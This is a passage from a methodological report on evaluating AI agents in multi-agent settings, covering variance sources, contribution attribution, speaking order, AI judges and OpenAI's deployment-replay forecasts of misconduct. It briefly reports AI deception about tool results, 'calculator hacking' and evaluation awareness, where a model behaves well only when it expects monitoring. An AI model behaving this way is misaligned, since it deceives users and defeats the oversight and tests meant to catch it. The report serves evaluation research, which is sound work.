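Here, an agent's identity combines its model, its assigned role (such as "chemist") and its position in one particular network. The model alone therefore explains at most about 6% of the variance, and possibly much less. The statement under discussion, the network and differences between runs explain the rest. An observer who saw an agent sway one discussion would learn very little about how influential it usually is.

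Averaging over many discussions can give a usable measure even when identity explains little of the variance in any one of them. If identity explains 5.75% of the variance in one discussion, it would explain about 55% of the variance in an average over 20 comparable discussions. But if all 20 discussions are about medical statements and the agent is always in the same place in the network, the average measures only how influential the agent is in that place on that kind of question.

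The study also tested forecasts on runs left out of the fitting. In networks that mixed different models, an agent's final belief was predicted from its own and its neighbours' current beliefs. Adding the agent's model and role improved these predictions by 1.4 to 3.2 points, on a scale where 100 is perfect. Predictions of how much the whole network would agree were better when based on how many agents held each belief than on which agents held it. Information about an agent may therefore help more with forecasting its conduct than with forecasting the group's outcome.

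These figures probably understate the differences between commercial models. All 15 models were versions of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, and the agents chose between fixed answers without writing to one another. An agent that could argue for its answer would have more ways to influence its neighbours.

#### Variation between runs and between scenarios

The other breakdown of score variance is only indirect evidence about groups, because it comes from tests in which a single voice agent talked to one simulated caller. *EVA-Bench* (Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 systems on 213 customer-service calls and repeated every call five times. For some of the systems, it divided the variance in each score into three sources.

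| Source of variance | Scores from AI judges | Scores from fixed rules |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated runs of the same scenario | 40% to 80% | 53% to 100% |
| Inconsistent judging | 6% to 38% | |

The remaining source of variation, differences between scenarios, accounted for between 0% and 47%. A given system could therefore handle the same call well once and badly the next time, and its results varied more between attempts at the same call than between different calls. On the combined accuracy score, the share of scenarios that a system passed at least once in five attempts was a median of 44 percentage points higher than its estimated chance of passing all five.

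The results from Bogavelli and colleagues do not show that exercise effects are smaller in AI agents than in people. They analysed each system separately, so their scenario component combines calls that are hard for every system with calls that are hard for one system in particular. Only the second kind changes the ranking and corresponds to the exercise effect. The calls were also much more similar to each other than a group discussion is to an in-basket exercise.

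Assessment centers normally give human candidates each exercise once, so they cannot tell whether a candidate is consistently better at group discussions or just had a good day. Some of the 35% at the promotion center may therefore be luck. With AI agents, a developer can repeat the exercise to separate consistent performance from luck.

For the same number of runs, using new scenarios still gives a more precise average score than repeating one scenario, as long as scenarios differ at all. Suppose scenarios account for 25% of the variance in one agent's scores, and repeated runs and judging account for the other 75%. Ten runs of one scenario reduce the variance of the average to 32.5% of a single run's variance (25 + 75/10), while one run of each of ten scenarios reduces it to 10% (25/10 + 75/10). Repeats are useful mainly for measuring how much an agent's behaviour varies in one situation,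 or when writing a new scenario takes much more work than running an old one.

### How many scenarios a general claim needs

A developer who calls a model "cooperative" is claiming that it would also compare well with other models in group scenarios that nobody has tried. If scores from any two scenarios correlate at an average of r, then the average over k scenarios should correlate with the average over k new ones at

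k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

The table shows how many scenarios are needed to reach a correlation of .70, which might be enough for a rough description, or .80, which is a safer standard for a claim about a model's character.

| Average correlation between two scenarios | Scenarios for .70 | Scenarios for .80 |
|---|---|---|
| .10 | 21 | 36 |
| .20 | 10 | 16 |
| .28 | 6 | 11 |
| .50 | 3 | 4 |

The row for .28 uses the correlation that Putka and Hoffman's figures imply between candidates' overall scores in two different exercises. If AI agents resemble people in this respect, a claim about a general disposition needs roughly ten scenarios. No published study gives the equivalent correlation for AI agents' conduct in groups, so a developer should estimate it from a pilot before deciding how many scenarios to use. Kumar and colleagues' six games would be about enough for .70 if they correlated with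 each other as strongly as assessment center exercises do, but some of the game scores seem to reflect a habit of choosing large numbers.

The scenarios also have to differ in the ways that future work might. A reasonable set would include shared resources, information split among agents, conflicting instructions and divided labour. It would place the agent sometimes with copies of itself and sometimes as a newcomer among unfamiliar agents.

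As with assessment centers, a group exercise can predict behaviour in a similar setting even if that behaviour does not carry over to other group work. Suppose a model's general tendency accounts for 30% of the variance in scores on a purchasing exercise, its particular strengths in purchasing account for 50%, and chance accounts for the rest. Scores should then correlate at about .80 with scores in another purchasing exercise, but at only .30 with scores in an unrelated group task. A developer choosing a model for a purchasing team can therefore use the exercise scores without knowing whether the model is cooperative in other settings.

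The developer has to check which settings count as similar. The Concordia finalists' ranking changed when their partners did, so a purchasing exercise with one fixed set of colleagues may not be enough. The developer could run four or five versions of the exercise, varying the suppliers, whether the manager is patient or hurried, and the models in the two existing roles. If the six candidates keep roughly the same order, the developer has some reason to expect that order in the real team. If a candidate's place depends on its colleagues, the developer should test it with the agents it will join.

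## Separating one agent's contribution from its group

A candidate's score in a group exercise depends partly on who else is in the group. Someone who looks decisive beside three attentive colleagues may look ineffective beside three who keep interrupting. Schneider (1992), in *The Effects of Group Variables on Evaluations of Individuals*, observed that assessment centers typically did nothing to control which candidates were grouped together, so a candidate's rating could be higher or lower than their abilities would predict.

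A simple model gives an idea of the size of the problem. Suppose a team has four members whose contributions vary equally and independently, and the team's result is their sum. Each member then accounts for a quarter of the variance in results, so one member's contribution correlates only .50 with the result of one team, even without any luck or scoring error. If the member works in k teams, each with new partners, the correlation between their contribution and their average result is

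1 / √(1 + 3/k)

This gives .82 for six teams and .89 for twelve.

### Group composition in human discussions

Other group members can change both what a candidate does and how assessors judge the same behaviour. Schneider tested only the effect on judgement, by having 167 psychology students rate one candidate in videotaped group exercises. The candidate behaved identically in every version, while Schneider varied how well the others performed, how successful the group appeared and how much its members depended on one another.

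Neither the companions' performance nor the group's success had a direct effect on the candidate's ratings. But the students held the candidate more responsible for the group's result when the companions were weak, and they gave higher ratings when they held him more responsible. Weak companions may therefore help a candidate slightly. The script kept the candidate's own behaviour constant, so the experiment can't show how much companions change that behaviour, an effect that may matter more.

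The instructions also affect how companions behave. *Leaderless Group Discussions* (Thornton, Rupp and Mueller-Hanson) distinguishes discussions with a common goal from those in which each person has their own, such as winning the biggest raise for a subordinate. Individual goals add competition, so a candidate who seems cooperative in one kind of discussion may not in the other.

Employers can reduce these differences by replacing the other candidates with trained role-players who follow a partial script. Medical schools have used such simulations since the 1960s. Globerson, Keeling and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Scalable Measurement of Durable Skills*, consider them reliable but think the scripting takes too much work for most other purposes. A role-player can also raise a planned problem, such as a complaint, so that every candidate must respond to it. *The interplay of elicitation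 and evaluation of trait-expressive behavior* (2015) tested such prompts in experiments and field studies. Making behaviour easier to observe improved agreement between assessors only when the rating method matched the behaviour the prompts were meant to draw out.

### Repeated random assignment

Another solution is to let the companions vary and average out their influence. Weidmann, Vecci and colleagues (2025), in *How Do You Identify a Good Manager?*, did this with human managers, and found that managers' contributions mattered greatly to their teams' success. The method has five steps:

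1. Test everyone alone on the skills that the group task requires.
2. Assign each candidate at random to several groups, with new partners each time.
3. Predict each group's score from its members' solo results.
4. Subtract the prediction from the group's actual score.
5. Average these differences for each candidate.

The table shows invented results for two candidates, A and B, who each work in three groups with partners from a pool of five.

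| Candidate | Partners | Predicted score | Actual score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | D and E | 70 | 62 | −8 |
| A | F and G | 82 | 80 | −2 |
| A | E and H | 70 | 68 | −2 |
| B | F and H | 76 | 84 | +8 |
| B | D and G | 64 | 66 | +2 |
| B | E and F | 70 | 78 | +8 |

If a developer saw only the second group for each candidate, A would seem better than B by 14 points. But on average, A's groups score 4 points below their predicted scores, and B's score 6 points above. Random assignment matters because a candidate that always worked with the same strong partners, or could choose them, would keep that advantage no matter how many groups the developer averaged.

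The average difference leaves out whatever solo skill explains, so it is the part of a group score that could add information to a benchmark score. A company that only wants the best team should instead look at the candidate's total contribution, which includes solo skill.

### A leadership test with AI followers

Repeated random assignment is hard to arrange with people, because many of them have to be available at the same time. *Measuring Human Leadership Skills with Artificially Intelligent Agents* (Weidmann, Xu and Deming, 2025) tested whether AI followers could replace most of the people. Each of 249 human leaders led six groups of three human followers and six groups of three AI followers running on OpenAI's GPT-4o. About half the leaders worked with the human groups first, and the rest started with the AI groups.

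The task was a hidden profile, as in Anthropic's experiments on group decisions. Followers could talk only to the leader, who had to collect the scattered clues and divide 100 percentage points among five possible answers. Before the group work, the leaders solved similar puzzles alone and took tests of typing speed and general reasoning. The researchers used these results to separate leadership from what they call "hard skills".

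| Measure of the leader | Raw correlation between the versions | Corrected correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Total contribution | .67 | .81 |
| Contribution beyond hard skills | .52 | .69 |

*The two versions used AI followers and human followers. The correction estimates what the correlation would be if both measured leaders without error.*

Someone using the test has only the actual scores, which include measurement error, so the raw correlations are the better guide to how well it works in practice. The gap between the raw and corrected correlations implies that an average over six groups measures a leader's contribution beyond hard skills with a reliability of about .75, compared with only about .34 for a single group. Reaching .80 would take eight groups, and reaching .90 would take 18.

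Leaders made a large difference in both versions. Replacing an average leader with one who was one standard deviation better raised a group's score by about .65 standard deviations, or .55 after controlling for hard skills. Weidmann and colleagues also report that the leader's identity explained 57% of the variance in scores with AI followers and 50% with human ones. These shares are too high, because with 249 leaders and six groups each, the leader's identity would appear to explain about 17% of the variance even if scores were random. The usual adjustment lowers the shares to about 48% and 40%.

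The AI version cost $23 per participant and ran without supervision, while the human version cost $114 and needed two researchers. But the AI version didn't capture everything that makes someone a good leader of people. Leaders who expressed more positive emotion did better with human followers, but this link was weaker and less certain with AI followers. Some leaders also said that strong human followers were better at filtering information and sometimes suggested ways to solve the puzzle.

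The study is good evidence that AI followers can stand in for human ones in this exercise. It provides no evidence on whether either version predicts leadership at work, and Weidmann and colleagues call testing this a crucial next step. Both versions used the same kind of puzzle, a day or two apart, so their agreement may partly reflect a special talent for such puzzles. All the leaders were human, and the agreement may not hold when the leader is an AI model.

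### AI teammates that steer the conversation

A free conversation may never produce the behaviour a developer wants to measure. If everyone agrees, for example, nobody has to resolve a conflict. Globerson and colleagues addressed this with Vantage, a Google system in which one person works with three AI teammates. A single language model writes all three teammates' lines and steers the conversation towards the skill being assessed. To test conflict resolution, it can have a teammate start a dispute and keep it going until the person has shown how they handle it.

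The researchers collected 373 half-hour conversations from 188 people aged 18 to 25. When the model steered the conversation towards the relevant skill, 85% of conversations contained enough evidence to rate conflict resolution and 92% enough to rate project management. People showed both skills significantly less often in their messages when three separate AI agents talked freely. Telling people to concentrate on the skill made no detectable difference.

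Globerson and colleagues accept that using AI teammates sacrifices some authenticity for more comparable and reliable scores. Steering also means that a score can show how someone handles a dispute, but not how often they would cause or prevent one. Two candidates may also face disputes of different difficulty, because the model adapts to what each of them writes.

The study didn't measure later performance because the researchers considered managers' or teachers' reports largely impractical to collect. Instead, they had a language model play people with a set level of skill and checked whether the system recovered that level. This can reveal faults in the scoring, but it doesn't show that real people with high scores collaborate better elsewhere.

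### Scripted, AI and human co-players

Large school assessments have used both scripted and human partners. In the 2015 round of PISA, the international test of 15-year-olds, students answered simulated teammates by choosing from a list of messages. The ATC21S project instead had pairs of students solve problems together through a chat window. The table compares these approaches with using actors and AI as partners.

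| Co-players | Control | Realism | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed script | Highest, since every candidate sees the same lines | Low, since partners can't respond to anything unplanned | Low once someone has written the script |
| Trained actors | High for planned events | High, though the actors know it is a test | High, for training and time |
| AI agents | Same model and instructions, but conversations diverge | Natural language, but partners may be too alike | $23 per participant in the leadership test |
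| Untrained people | Lowest | Highest | $114 per participant in the leadership test |

Partners that follow a fixed script are enough for narrow questions, such as whether an agent notices that one source is lying. Questions about persuasion or compromise require partners that can change their positions.

### Realistic totals from unrealistic individuals

AI co-players can produce a believable group result without behaving like the people they replace. In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to repeat a large human experiment in which hundreds of participants in a network chose in each round whether to cooperate with their neighbours or exploit them. From nine open-weight models, the researchers chose a version of Llama 4 because its overall cooperation came closest to the human data.

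Cooperation among the agents fell early and then levelled off, as it did in the human experiment. But the agents differed from one another much less than people did.

| Network | People, average | Agents, average | People, spread | Agents, spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular grid, fixed neighbours | 37% | 29% | 17 | 7 |
| Uneven network, changing neighbours | 32% | 36% | 21 | 9 |

*Share of rounds in which participants cooperated. The spread is the standard deviation between individuals, in percentage points.*

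In the uneven network, the average cooperation rates of people and agents are only four points apart. But if individual rates roughly follow a bell curve, about one person in five cooperated more than half the time, compared with about one agent in seventeen. A candidate tested among these agents would rarely meet a very cooperative partner, so the developer would learn little about how the candidate treats one.

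In the fixed grid, after an agent had defected, the link between its neighbours' cooperation and its next choice was also the reverse of the human pattern. This is a serious problem for attribution, because a candidate influences its group through how others respond. Replacing a fifth of the agents with random players made some results more human-like but did not correct the agents' responses to their neighbours.

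In a purchasing team with two AI agents and a human manager, human-like simulation matters mainly for the manager, because the developer can run the actual models in the other two roles. The developer should compare the simulated manager with records of real managers, including how many orders they approve, how they react to bad news, and how much they differ from one another.

### Speaking order

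A candidate's apparent influence also depends on when it speaks. In *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology*, Bajaj, Singh and colleagues (2026) had four agents, playing a regulator, a data scientist, a risk manager and a consumer advocate, assess in sequence 5,760 invented loan applications. Each agent saw the earlier agents' decisions and reasons, and the last one made the final decision. Within each experiment, all four ran on the same model, and only their order changed.

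| Model | Orders tested | Lowest approval rate | Highest approval rate | Range, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 24 | 36.4% | 95.4% | 59 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 71.5% | 93.2% | 22 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 8 | 71.5% | 93.0% | 21 |

Changing the speaking order moved the small Llama model's approval rate by up to 59 percentage points. This figure is uncertain because the paper's main text gives the lowest rate as 67%, which would make the range about 28 points. Approval tended to be lowest when the risk manager spoke first.

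Bajaj and colleagues argue that larger models make such effects stronger, but in their own data the range was much smaller for the two large models. Their better evidence is that agents running on large models agreed with one another more than 99.9% of the time and almost never corrected an earlier mistake. In such a group, the first agent to speak seems to make the whole contribution, even though all four agents are the same model.

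Agents that vote independently avoid the problem, since none of them sees the others' answers. But independent voting doesn't test how agents influence one another, and combining the votes can introduce new errors. When a judge running on the small Llama model combined four independent opinions, it approved 98% of applications, including 95% of those with low credit scores.

A developer comparing candidates should therefore test each one in every speaking position equally often. If the deployed team always works in one order, the developer should test mainly in that order, because an average over positions the agent will never occupy predicts its deployment behaviour poorly.

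### Checklists, outcomes and judges

Developers can score a group run by counting specific actions, measuring the team's result or asking a judge to rate the transcript. Counting actions against a checklist works best when they leave a clear record, such as whether the agent told the manager about a late delivery before the manager approved the order. This separates the agent's conduct from its colleagues' mistakes, but misses good or bad behaviour that isn't on the list. Developers can use the team's result to measure one agent only if they compare results across groups.

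Judges can assess tone, tact and the quality of an argument, but their reliability varies. In *PHMForge*, Li, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared human and AI raters while building a test of industrial maintenance agents. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than expected by chance. Alpha was between .74 and .82 for two human experts, depending on the question, and .61 for the AI judge, Claude Sonnet 4.

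*Beyond Static Leaderboards* cites this result as evidence that AI judges are weaker raters than experts. But the raters were scoring 30 test scenarios for realism, difficulty and correctness, not agents' conduct. The AI judge may have done worse because it lacked engineering experience, which matters less for deciding whether an agent interrupted a colleague.

People agree less when they rate conduct in groups. After several rounds of practice, two experts who rated the Vantage conversations had agreement scores of only .45 to .64, on a different measure that also corrects for chance. The AI judge agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other, but the researchers improved its agreement by having it rate every message 20 times and then fitting a regression to the human ratings.

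#### Consistency without accuracy

Combining a judge's repeated ratings makes them more consistent, but not necessarily more accurate. *From Tasks to Traits* (2026) used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to infer personality and intelligence from transcripts of brief online assessment center discussions with 363 people. Combining several runs gave reliabilities of .75 to .92, but the ratings correlated only .07 to .20 with the participants' scores on tests of the same traits.

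Trained human raters did no better on most traits, so the short discussions may have contained little information about personality. Either way, a developer who checked only whether the judge gave the same ratings when run again would trust them far too much.

A second AI judge may not be an independent check either. In *Potential and Perils of Large Language Models as Judges* (2025), two older models, Claude 2.1 and Titan Express, gave matching ratings of text summaries 91% of the time, but matched human ratings only 79% and 78% of the time. Some other pairs of models agreed with each other no more than they agreed with people, so the risk depends on the pair. Combining human and AI raters looks more promising. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (Song, Lee and Jiao, 2025) found that human raters of Chinese-language exams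 were more reliable than AI raters overall, and that using both improved reliability.

Judges are also more accurate when they have objective information. ECONtribute's *Artificial intelligence exhibits human-like behavior in performance evaluation* describes an experiment in which human and AI raters received the same imperfect but objective information about people's work. The AI ratings were far more accurate, partly because human raters tended to be more generous when a rating determined someone's bonus. A judge of group transcripts should therefore see a record of what each agent knew and did, as well as what it said.

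### A specification for the purchasing team

People can't repeat a discussion as if it had never happened, so studies of people need random assignment to make groups comparable. A developer can test every AI candidate with the same partners, starting from the same point. Differences between groups then affect all the candidates equally, and the developer needs random selection only to make the partners representative of those a candidate may meet later.

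To test the six candidate models, the developer could create eight partner groups, each with two other agents and a type of manager drawn at random from those the company might use. The new model always joins a group with established instructions and habits, as in the visitor mode of the Concordia contest. Four speaking orders are enough for each participant to speak once in every position and once directly after each of the others.

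| Order | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Candidate | Supplier agent | Manager | Contract agent |
| 2 | Supplier agent | Contract agent | Candidate | Manager |
| 3 | Contract agent | Manager | Supplier agent | Candidate |
| 4 | Manager | Candidate | Contract agent | Supplier agent |

With three runs of each combination, testing each candidate takes 8 × 4 × 3 = 96 runs. If the company may later move the agent to another job, the developer should repeat the test with the candidate finding suppliers or checking contracts, and report the results for each job separately.

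A seventh model, such as the one the company uses now, should also take the candidate's place in all 96 runs. A candidate's contribution is then its team's average score minus the team's average score with this reference model. The leave-one-out measure would instead compare the team with a smaller one, but the company isn't choosing between team sizes.

As with scenarios, adding partner groups improves precision more than adding repeats. Suppose a candidate's true advantage over the reference model varies between partner groups with a standard deviation of 6 points, and chance variation in the difference between two matching runs has a standard deviation of 12 points. With 96 pairs of matching runs spread evenly over 8 groups, the standard error of the average advantage is √(36/8 + 144/96), or about 2.4 points. Doubling the number of repeats in each group lowers it only to 2.3, while spreading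 the original 96 pairs over 16 groups lowers it to 1.9.

The developer should report at least three results for each candidate: its own conduct, the team's result and its contribution compared with the reference model. The developer should also report the spread across partner groups alongside each average, because a model that helps six groups and badly harms two may be a worse choice than one that helps all eight a little.

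When a judge has to rate an agent's conduct, the developer should remove the models' names from the transcripts and have people rate a sample of them. The developer can also run a test suggested by Schneider's experiment, which is to keep the candidate's messages the same, edit the transcript so that the team succeeds or fails for reasons unrelated to the candidate, and see whether the judge's rating of the candidate changes. If the rating changes, the judge is giving the candidate credit or blame for the group's result.

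The last check uses the log, so it needs no judge. In some runs, the developer gives only the candidate a fact that should stop an order, such as a new delivery date, and provides a form for reporting such changes to the manager. The log then shows whether the candidate filed the correct date before the manager approved the order. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* describes a similar approach in Gaia2, a benchmark whose software compares an agent's actions and their timing with a plan written by people. On 450 runs that people had labelled, the software had a precision of .99 and a recall of .95.

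For each model, the developer can ask the judge whether the candidate reported the date, then compare the judge's answers with the log. If the judge is right 95% of the time about one model and 80% of the time about another, its errors may explain part of any difference between the two models' conduct scores.

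## Testing forecasts against behaviour in deployment

A test log can show whether a candidate agent told the manager about a new delivery date. To find out whether the test predicts behaviour at work, the developer also needs a record of what the chosen agent does with real orders. OpenAI has compared forecasts with records of deployed behaviour for several of its chat models. It made the forecasts by replaying conversations, with no group involved, and many were close to what happened.

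### What to count after release

Employers usually rely on supervisors' ratings, but a developer can count events in an agent's logs.

| Criterion | Example for the purchasing team | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Rate of specified misconduct | Share of late deliveries the agent hides | Misconduct that nobody has defined or that the grader overlooks |
| Completed work | Share of orders finished without help | How difficult the orders were and how well the agent treated people |
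| User corrections | Share of orders the manager sends back | Mistakes the manager doesn't notice or quietly fixes |
| Incidents | Reports of serious losses | Unreported cases and the amount of work the agent did |

Task completion can be a poor guide to service quality. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customers in τ-bench, a test of customer service agents. The test's automatic score, which checks whether the agent left the database in the right state, was largely unrelated to people's ratings of the service. In *Screen Before You Serve*, Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues (2026) report a similar gap with real customers at the bank Nubank. A new model raised the share of customers who finished without asking for human help by 8.82 percentage points, but customer satisfaction did not change significantly.

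Incident reports alone cannot give a failure rate, because they cover only the failures that someone noticed and reported, and they don't record how much work the agent did. Suppose model A has 12 reported incidents in 100,000 orders and model B has 3 in 10,000. B's reported rate is two and a half times as high. But if people reported a tenth of A's incidents and half of B's, the true rates are 120 and 60 per 100,000, so A is worse. A developer who grades a random sample of all the agent's work avoids both problems, although rare failures may not appear in the sample.

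### How OpenAI replays a deployment

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe OpenAI's method, which has five steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the new replies for kinds of misconduct that nobody has been tracking.
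4. Have an AI grader with fixed instructions label every reply. The share of replies with each kind of misconduct is the forecast, which the researchers then freeze.
5. After release, run the same grader on the new model's real replies and compare the rates.

The researchers used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series, between August 2025 and March 2026. They tracked 20 categories, from hateful content to deception about tool results. For GPT-5.4, they froze the final forecasts after the model's release but before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The forecasts for earlier models were retrospective.

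Using one grader throughout makes the two rates comparable, but a forecast can accurately predict the grader's labels even if the grader misses the same misconduct in both measurements. The method is also limited by sampling, and OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) warns that it cannot be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages.

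### How accurate the forecasts were

The simplest forecast is whether a kind of misconduct will become more or less common. Williams and colleagues compared their simulation with OpenAI's existing test, a set of difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. In 13 cases covered by both methods, the real rate of misconduct changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction of change correctly in 12 of these cases (92%), while the difficult prompts did so in seven (54%).

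The gap is less certain than it looks. Three of the six misses for the difficult prompts were in one category, extremism, where every model had a failure rate of zero on the prompts, so the test predicted no change. Only four of the 13 cases came from GPT-5.4, the one model with blinded forecasts. When smaller changes are included, each method was right about seven of the nine GPT-5.4 categories that both covered.

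OpenAI reports that the forecasts of actual rates were off by a median factor of 1.5. Across 60 combinations of category and model, predicted and actual rates had a correlation of .91 on a logarithmic scale. But much of that correlation arises because some kinds of misconduct are always far more common than others. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation with actual rates of about .88 for the simulation's forecasts and .87 for forecasts that assume the previous model's rates would continue.

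A harder test compares the predicted changes with the real ones. On the same scale, the correlation between them for GPT-5.4 is about .40 over all 20 categories, or .73 without the category with the largest error. These figures may be somewhat too high, because the predicted and real changes are both measured from the same previous rate, so any error in that rate affects both.

Using the previous rates as a forecast also takes almost no work, and the simulation did not improve on them overall. It was more accurate in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average error was no lower on the researchers' statistical measure. It was more accurate in eight of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the other nine. Williams and colleagues stress the categories with large changes because these matter most for a release decision. But a forecast of no change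 is bound to do badly in categories chosen because they changed, and a developer doesn't know beforehand which those will be.

The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had searched the web. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The previous model's rate had been 11.0, so the simulation predicted a steep fall, but the behaviour became three times as common. The method did better when this behaviour first appeared, in GPT-5.1. A retrospective audit of simulated replies would have revealed it before release.

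### Errors from the simulation and from changed traffic

A replay can be wrong because the simulated environment differs from the real product, or because people talk to the new model about different things. Williams and colleagues separated the two by also replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. In that replay the traffic is right, so any remaining error comes from the environment. The total error is the product of two ratios:

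forecast ÷ real rate = (replay of old traffic ÷ replay of new traffic) × (replay of new traffic ÷ real rate)

A forecast can be fairly accurate because two large errors partly cancel. Suppose the real rate is 20 per 100,000, a replay of the new traffic gives 10, and a replay of the old traffic, which is the forecast, gives 15. The replay environment halves the rate and the older traffic raises it by half, so the forecast is only a quarter too low.

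For GPT-5.4, the environment caused most of the worst errors. With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. The researchers suspect that the main cause was a difference between their sampling software and ChatGPT's, which they have since corrected. The small effect of changed traffic is encouraging, but these models were successive versions of one product. A company that replaced a chatbot with a team of agents could expect its traffic to change much more.

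Agents are also harder to replay because they use tools. An unreleased model cannot safely edit live files or send real messages, so OpenAI has another model simulate the tools' responses. Williams and colleagues tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. They gave the simulator the original session, a matching copy of the code, past tool results and read-only network access. When a model had to pick the real session from a pair, it chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, up from 11.6% when the simulator lacked these resources. This shows that the simulated sessions looked real, but the test did not measure how accurately they predict misconduct.

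OpenAI has since used the method on a newer agent, GPT-6 Astra. According to Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*, Astra received about half as many serious misconduct flags as GPT-5.6 Sol in a replay of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. This will support the method only if Astra's real coding work shows a similar difference.

#### Replays with public conversations

Outsiders cannot see ChatGPT's private traffic, so the researchers repeated the exercise with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from 1.75-fold to 2.44-fold. In 63.9% of comparisons, they correctly predicted from the public data which of two models would have the lower rate of a given type of misconduct.

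*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) ranked five OpenAI models within each category by WildChat rates and by real rates. The average rank correlation was .57. This measure is more useful to a developer choosing between models than a correlation across categories, though it covers only five models. For six categories connected with agents' work, such as lying about tools, forecast errors were about 37 times as large as for the other categories. Old chat logs are therefore a poor basis for forecasting how an agent will behave in a purchasing team.

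### Replay as a rival to group evaluation

The developer in the purchasing example could replay the team's own logs and have each of the six candidates write the messages at points where the current agent had to write to a colleague. The candidates would see real requests, real supplier problems and everything the other agents and the manager had written, so the developer would not have to invent scenarios or simulate anyone. The replay would also use a representative sample of the actual work. A group evaluation therefore has to improve on this replay as well as on benchmarks.

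But nobody answers the new message, so if a candidate makes a false claim about a supplier, the replay cannot show whether the contract agent repeats it, whether the manager notices, or how the candidate responds to an objection. Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns, but only in preliminary experiments on chat, where they graded one reply at a time. That measure would not capture harm that builds up as several agents react to one another.

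People's reactions to models can even reverse a comparison between them. *When Both Sides Adapt* (Li, 2026) gives an example in which 100 people ask each of two models to write a routine email. Both models produce a usable draft 90% of the time, but model B's drafts are more often excellent, which encourages people to ask it for a difficult email next.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Success on routine emails | 90% | 90% |
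| Success on difficult emails | 30% | 70% |
| Second requests, routine and difficult | 80 and 10 | 10 and 80 |
| Success in the second round | 83.3% | 72.2% |
| Average over both rounds | 86.7% | 81.1% |

B is at least as good as A at both kinds of email, yet its success rate in use is lower. B does better in a replay, where both models get the same requests, but worse in a live trial, where each model gets the requests it attracts. Similarly, a manager might trust a good purchasing agent with harder orders and then have to send more of them back. Anyone measuring performance in deployment should therefore record how difficult each order was.

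Li also shows why long interactions can be hard to measure. In a simple linear model, a is how strongly a user's next request depends on the last reply, and b is how strongly the reply depends on the request. If a × b is below 1, adding turns makes the estimated difference between two AI models more precise, but if it is above 1, the variance of the estimate grows exponentially with the number of turns. A few very long group runs could therefore be less informative than many short ones.

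### Simulated partners compared with real people

A simulation in which the other party responds can capture some of these reactions, provided the responses resemble those of real people. Zhou and colleagues compared 31 simulated customers with their human participants. The simulated customers were too cooperative, gave too much information at once and rarely showed frustration, so agents succeeded more often with them than with people. Using more capable models did not reliably make the simulated customers more realistic.

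The choice of simulator can also change which agent looks best. *Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) cites a test of sales agents in which models' scores with two simulated customers correlated at only .24.

Nubank had better results. Alcobaça and colleagues report that simulated and real scores correlated highly across four versions of a support agent the bank had deployed. But with only four versions, even a correlation of .94 would not be statistically significant. They then used more than 16,000 simulated conversations to choose a new model, which did well in the live trial described above. The trial shows that the simulation helped them find a good model, but not that it ranked the candidates correctly, because the rejected ones never served customers.

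Ivey, Liang and colleagues (2026) made a more systematic comparison in *InterviewPlayground*. They tested five AI interviewers on three topics: weight management, Asian American politics and the use of AI at work. On each topic, each interviewer spoke to 30 real people (450 in total) and 30 simulated ones. The researchers gave each simulated participant memories and traits such as talkativeness and willingness to disclose private information.

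Average results with simulated and real people correlated .86 over 12 measures. Ten of the correlations were .74 or higher, including those for how well the interviewers covered their topics and adapted their questions. The lowest were .67 for participants' overall experience and .60 for their comfort, the only two measures for which the real participants provided the ratings. For eight of the other ten, the same AI judge rated both sets of transcripts, so any bias towards one interviewer's style would raise the correlation.

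The transcripts suggest another reason for the lower figures. Simulated participants told the interviewer when a question made them uncomfortable, so the interviewer moved on. Real participants more often kept quiet and complained in the survey afterwards. A simulated manager who always objects aloud could likewise make a pushy purchasing agent look more considerate than it is.

The 450 participants make each average fairly precise, but the correlations come from 15 averages and only five interviewers, all running on the same model. The correlations also mix differences between interviewers with differences between topics. The researchers matched the simulated participants' traits to survey answers from the real ones, which a developer could not do before deployment. The study is still good evidence that a simulation with responsive partners can forecast how agents behave with people, but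 every interview was one-to-one, so the study provides no evidence about groups.

### When a model recognises a test

Personnel psychologists distinguish maximum performance, what people can do when they know someone is watching and try their hardest, from typical performance, what they do on an ordinary day. A candidate can listen patiently through a one-hour group discussion and still interrupt colleagues every week. Assessment centers mostly measure maximum performance, but employers usually want to predict typical performance.

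The AI counterpart is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model might behave better in a test because it expects someone to check, or worse because it concludes that its actions have no real consequences. OpenAI calls any reasoning about grading or oversight that lies outside the task's story "metagaming". An agent that behaves well only when it expects monitoring may behave worse in the parts of its job where it expects none.

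Williams and colleagues measured awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways.

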